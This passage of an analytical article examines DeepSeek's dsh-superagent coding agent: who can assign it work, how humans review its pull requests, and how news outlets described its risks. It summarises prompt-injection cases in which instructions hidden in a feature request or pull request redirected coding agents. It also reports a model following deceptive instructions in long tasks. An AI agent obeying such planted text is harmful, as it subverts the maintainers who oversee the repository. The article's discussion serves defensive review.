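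Copilot does not receive comments from people without write access, whereas they can give dsh-superagent work when a scope is opened. Copilot's stricter rule did not stop the attack described earlier, in which a maintainer assigned Copilot a feature request with hidden instructions. But the delay before checks run gives someone a chance to notice that a change to a button also edits the build script.

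GitHub can enforce these rules because it runs both the Copilot agent and the site. It treats DeepSeek's prototype like any other user because the prototype uses an ordinary account. Branch protection can reproduce much of Copilot's arrangement, but the team has to set it up.

### How well people review AI-written code

Most of these safeguards end with a person reading the change. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked maintainers of three open-source projects to judge AI-written fixes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, which shows that careful reviewers can find problems tests miss. The fixes came from models released up to late 2025, so the share may be lower now.

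Reviewers are less reliable at finding security flaws. Braz and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 developers to review code with a common vulnerability. Sixty (41%) missed it even after being warned that it was there. People wrote that code, but there is little reason to expect the same flaw to be easier to find in code written by an agent.

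*Less is More* (Braz et al., 2022), a follow-up experiment, found that developers were about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability when asked to focus on security. A detailed checklist added no significant benefit. A team could therefore have the agent ask for a security review in pull requests that touch passwords, payments or outside input.

A second model would be a sensible addition to human review. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) found that models trained to criticize code caught more bugs in ChatGPT's answers than people paid to review them, and models have improved a great deal since then. However, text planted in the code could mislead the second model too.

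People also skip reviews. In a survey published in January 2026 by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it to a project's history. Sonar benefits from such results, and developers commit code before merging it. Still, the results suggest that distrust alone does not make people review code carefully.

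According to 字母榜, DeepSeek's documentation for the prototype treats every message, notification, question and setting as a demand on attention. But the company's safe use policy for the underlying software tells users to always review the agent's code and tests carefully, and to require human approval for anything that could cause significant changes. In 李's account, people still have a role in the design, but it shifts from supervising the work to making decisions and accepting results.

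Reviewing pull requests can take a lot of time. If the invented team from the earlier example received seven a day and spent 15 minutes on each, reviewing would take an hour and 45 minutes a day. Requiring two approvals would double that. Over 250 working days, the team would review 1,750 pull requests. If 1% had a serious flaw and reviewers missed 40% of those flaws, about seven flawed pull requests would pass review each year.

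The team can save time on changes where mistakes would do little harm. It might spend two minutes reviewing a spelling correction, but require a code owner's review for changes to payments, login and the workflow files. Small pull requests also help because they are easier to review in full. A team that lets the agent merge some changes without review should list the exempt files, rather than exempt a category such as "documentation", and enforce the list through GitHub. An installation script that isn't on the list would then need approval even if a Worker classified it as part of the guide.

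## How news outlets described the risks

The first news reports left out most of these settings. TechNode covered the release in three paragraphs, and the Russian business daily Kommersant covered it in four, in *DeepSeek показала ИИ-помощника для выполнения задач из рабочих чатов* (2026). Readers could also form opposite ideas of whether the agent acts without a request.

### Bloomberg's description and the default

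Bloomberg described an agent that monitors group chats and suggests solutions "without being summoned." Pogorelec reported a day later that the default setting does not allow this. The two accounts seem to conflict, but both can be accurate because Bloomberg described what the software can do, while Pogorelec described how it behaves until someone changes the setting.

Bloomberg's phrase "without being summoned" fits the agent in auto mode but not in its default mode. Suppose a team connects a Feishu chat and keeps the default. When somebody writes "imports fail on empty files" without addressing the agent, it records that it would have taken the work but does not fix the bug. If the team is satisfied with these records and switches to auto mode, and a team rule covers a similar complaint, the agent may fix the bug and open a pull request.

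The word "monitor" applies on both days, because the agent has to assess a message before it can record it as work it would have accepted. The default contradicts only the part of Bloomberg's sentence about suggestions, so 雷峰网's objection that Bloomberg had described DeepSeek's internal system is stronger for the suggestions than for the monitoring. If a team connects only GitHub, the agent has no chats to monitor in either mode.

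Bloomberg probably added to the confusion by attributing the ability to DeepSeek's WeChat post, which is the design article, in a sentence about the open-source release. The design article mixes proposals with examples from the internal system, so readers could easily conclude that anyone who downloaded the code would get an agent that behaved like DeepSeek's own. A phrase such as "if a team allows it" would have prevented this.

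Other outlets repeated the description with small changes. Белкин's (2026) *Китайская DeepSeek представила конкурента ИИ-агентам OpenAI и Anthropic* closely matches Bloomberg's wording, but cites the WeChat post only for the release and describes the chat monitoring without attribution. Kitson's (2026) *DeepSeek launches AI agent that can carry out programming tasks independently* keeps the attribution and adds that the agent's proactive work "reduces the need for constant human oversight".

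DeepSeek's manual has the narrower aim of taking up little human attention. According to Constantin, the South China Morning Post described the goal as sparing people from coordinating several agents and checking on them. A team can stop following the agent's sessions and still read every pull request. A manager who took Kitson's sentence literally might also drop the pull request review, which in the public code is often the last check before a change reaches users.

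Some outlets used more cautious wording. In *DeepSeek wants to steal Claude Code and Codex's lunch*, Pal (2026) wrote that the agent "aims to" spot problems and suggest solutions without a prompt. Global Times described what a "proposed system" would do. That wording suits an article about a design better than Bloomberg's "can".

### Who can give the agent work

Constantin wrote that "an approved person" asks for work, TechNode referred to "authorized requests", and Kommersant to a team member with the appropriate permissions. All three suggest that somebody has vetted each requester. This is true if a team relies on its list of allowed users, but Pogorelec adds that a team can also open a scope to anyone who mentions the agent there.

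TechNode's wording can be read to include everyone in an opened scope, since the team has in effect authorized them. Kommersant's wording leaves out strangers who comment on a public repository, because they are not team members, so a maintainer who had read only Kommersant would have little reason to wonder who else could assign work.

TechNode's headline calls the agent "proactive", although the article mentions only its responses to authorized requests. Constantin and Kommersant both report that the agent may also act under a rule the team has written.

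The longest discussion of limits came from 字母榜, a commentary account that posted its article on ifeng's platform for outside contributors. The article argues that the more proactive an agent is, the more its boundaries matter, and compares the agent to a new employee. At first, a manager reads the employee's plans before any work begins, then hands over authority gradually after making clear which results need approval and when the employee must stop and ask.

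This advice is sensible and resembles the documented move from default to auto mode. But trust in an employee lasts longer than trust in an agent, because a new policy or model can suddenly change the agent's judgment.

字母榜 also uses "boundaries" mostly to mean good manners. It describes the agent's restraint as not reporting progress until it has a result, not acting without permission, and not sending unnecessary messages. Two of these are about interruptions. The drawback it stresses is how many tokens the agent uses. It says much more about how the agent avoids bothering colleagues than about what a colleague could make it do.

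| | Who can start work | What it does with chats | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | Nobody has to summon it | Monitors them for feedback on coding issues | Suggests solutions |
| Constantin | An approved person, or a team rule | Can "listen to" Feishu | Replies, for example with a pull request |
| Pogorelec | An allowed user, anyone in an opened scope, or a team rule | Assesses unaddressed messages but by default accepts none as work | People merge unless a prompt names another account |
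| TechNode | Whoever makes an authorized request | Receives requests through them | Returns results such as pull requests |
| Kommersant | A team member with permission, or a team rule | Takes requests from them | Can prepare a proposed change |
| Kitson | Not covered | Follows developers' conversations | Suggests solutions |
| 字母榜 | Whoever asks it, or a written rule | Filters messages by fixed rules, then by a model's judgment | Submits a pull request for a person to accept |

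Pogorelec's article is the only one in the table that explains both the default and the merge rules. A team deciding whether to install the prototype would learn more from her short article than from the others, even though 字母榜's is several times longer.

### "Reads", "watches" and "monitors"

The Next Web wrote in the on-page headline of Constantin's article that the agent "reads team chats", and in the title for sharing on social media that it "takes coding work" from them. Pogorelec's headline describes an agent that "watches team chats for work".

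These verbs lead to different guesses about whether the agent gets a message that asks for nothing, such as "Jonas is off sick, so ask Mei". Someone who had read that the agent takes work from chats, or receives requests through them, would probably assume that it doesn't, while someone who had read that it reads chats would assume that it does. If the team lets Feishu deliver every message in the group, the second reader is closer to the truth, even in default mode.

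"Monitors" also suggests that the agent checks whether employees are working, since employers monitor staff for that reason. Bloomberg used the word only for feedback on coding issues, and none of these reports describes the agent as a tool for checking on employees. Pogorelec's "watches team chats for work" is similarly ambiguous. She means that the agent looks for tasks, but a hurried reader could think it checks whether people are working.

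"Reads" is the best of the three verbs because it describes what happens to the text without implying why. It is still too strong for a team that has connected only GitHub, or whose Feishu app receives only messages that mention the agent.

No outlet could tell readers who receives the text or how long they keep it, whichever verb it used. Those questions were already in the news ten days before the release, when Servan (2026), in *DeepSeek : faut-il s'inquiéter pour la confidentialité de ses données ?*, reported that the United States had banned DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies, citing security risks and data transfers to China. The ban did not affect private individuals, but Servan recommended that they avoid sharing sensitive information with the service.

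That advice works for a chatbot, where people decide what to type, but it works badly for an agent in a team chat, where people are writing to their colleagues. The person who connects the agent to the chat needs the advice instead.

### Warnings about security

Pogorelec's article in Help Net Security describes the rules for requests and merging. It reports no vulnerability, does not assess privacy and quotes no outside expert. Readers might still mistake it for a security review because Help Net Security covers computer security.

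Pogorelec writes that a message "can't expand what the agent is allowed to do", because the host enforces the lists and rules. A reader could take this to mean that text planted in a bug report is harmless, but such text can still mislead a Worker. The article's practical advice, to review the agent's records before switching to auto mode, does not address hostile messages.

Kommersant reported a broader warning from DeepSeek's developers, who said that the prototype might contain errors and recommended checking and adapting the code before using it. 雷峰网 later found that the prototype discards some bug reports, which supports the warning.

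Smith (2026), in *DeepSeek Wants Coding Agents to Stop Waiting for Instructions*, named the widest range of problems. Writing for people who run software teams, he listed permissions, the security of the pipeline (the automated steps that build, test and release code), observability (how well people can see what a system is doing) and code verification. This is a good list of things to check before installing the agent, but it isn't evidence that anything has gone wrong in these areas.

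More specific criticism had appeared in August, when DeepSeek released the underlying software. A post on hyrax.dev, a software vendor's blog, compared DeepSeek Harness with a case involving Google's ADK, a toolkit for building agents. The security firm Pillar had found that instructions hidden in a pull request could redirect an agent that sorted incoming work and had a collaborator's access to the repository. Pillar's finding was treated as a flaw to disclose, whereas DeepSeek warned users in its policy that its agent might follow commands embedded in content. The post concluded that DeepSeek was treating as a feature what counted as a bug in Google's case.

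The comparison is fair about the danger but not about DeepSeek's warning. DeepSeek did not present the behaviour as desirable, and because nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, telling users about it is better than staying silent. But a warning in a policy document helps only the people who see it, and Pogorelec, TechNode, Kommersant, Kitson and 字母榜 did not mention it in their coverage of dsh-superagent.

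They also left out Tencent's August test of DeepSeek Harness and the severe sandbox flaw that DeepSeek fixed that month, both of which were public more than two months before the release. Three days before the release, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier ones but could still follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

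One sentence linking the new code to what is known about its underlying software would have told readers more about the risk than another description of the agent as proactive, even though a short news item can't cover everything known about that software.

### Questions the coverage left open

None of those five articles explains how long the agent keeps chat text, who can open its records, or whether it might repeat something from a private chat to people outside it. 字母榜 comes closest by describing DeepSeek's division between cloud and device, but readers could wrongly conclude that the text they write never leaves the device.

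The articles also leave open who can edit the lists and rules, and whether opening a public repository lets every GitHub user assign work. A reporter could probably have answered both questions by reading the public code or asking DeepSeek. It is harder to find out how often the agent takes on work it should have left alone, or how often planted text misleads it, because someone would have to install the prototype and send it many messages. That is a lot to expect within two days of a release on a Saturday evening. 雷峰网 installed it and found real faults, but did not measure either rate.

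The first reports contained little criticism, and DeepSeek is not known to have replied publicly to the later criticism from 雷峰网. By 1 December, it had also not answered users' reports of the notification fault.

DeepSeek fixed the sandbox flaw in DeepSeek Harness, and a month of silence about a research prototype does not show that it would ignore a serious vulnerability. But a team that runs dsh-superagent should be prepared to make its own repairs.
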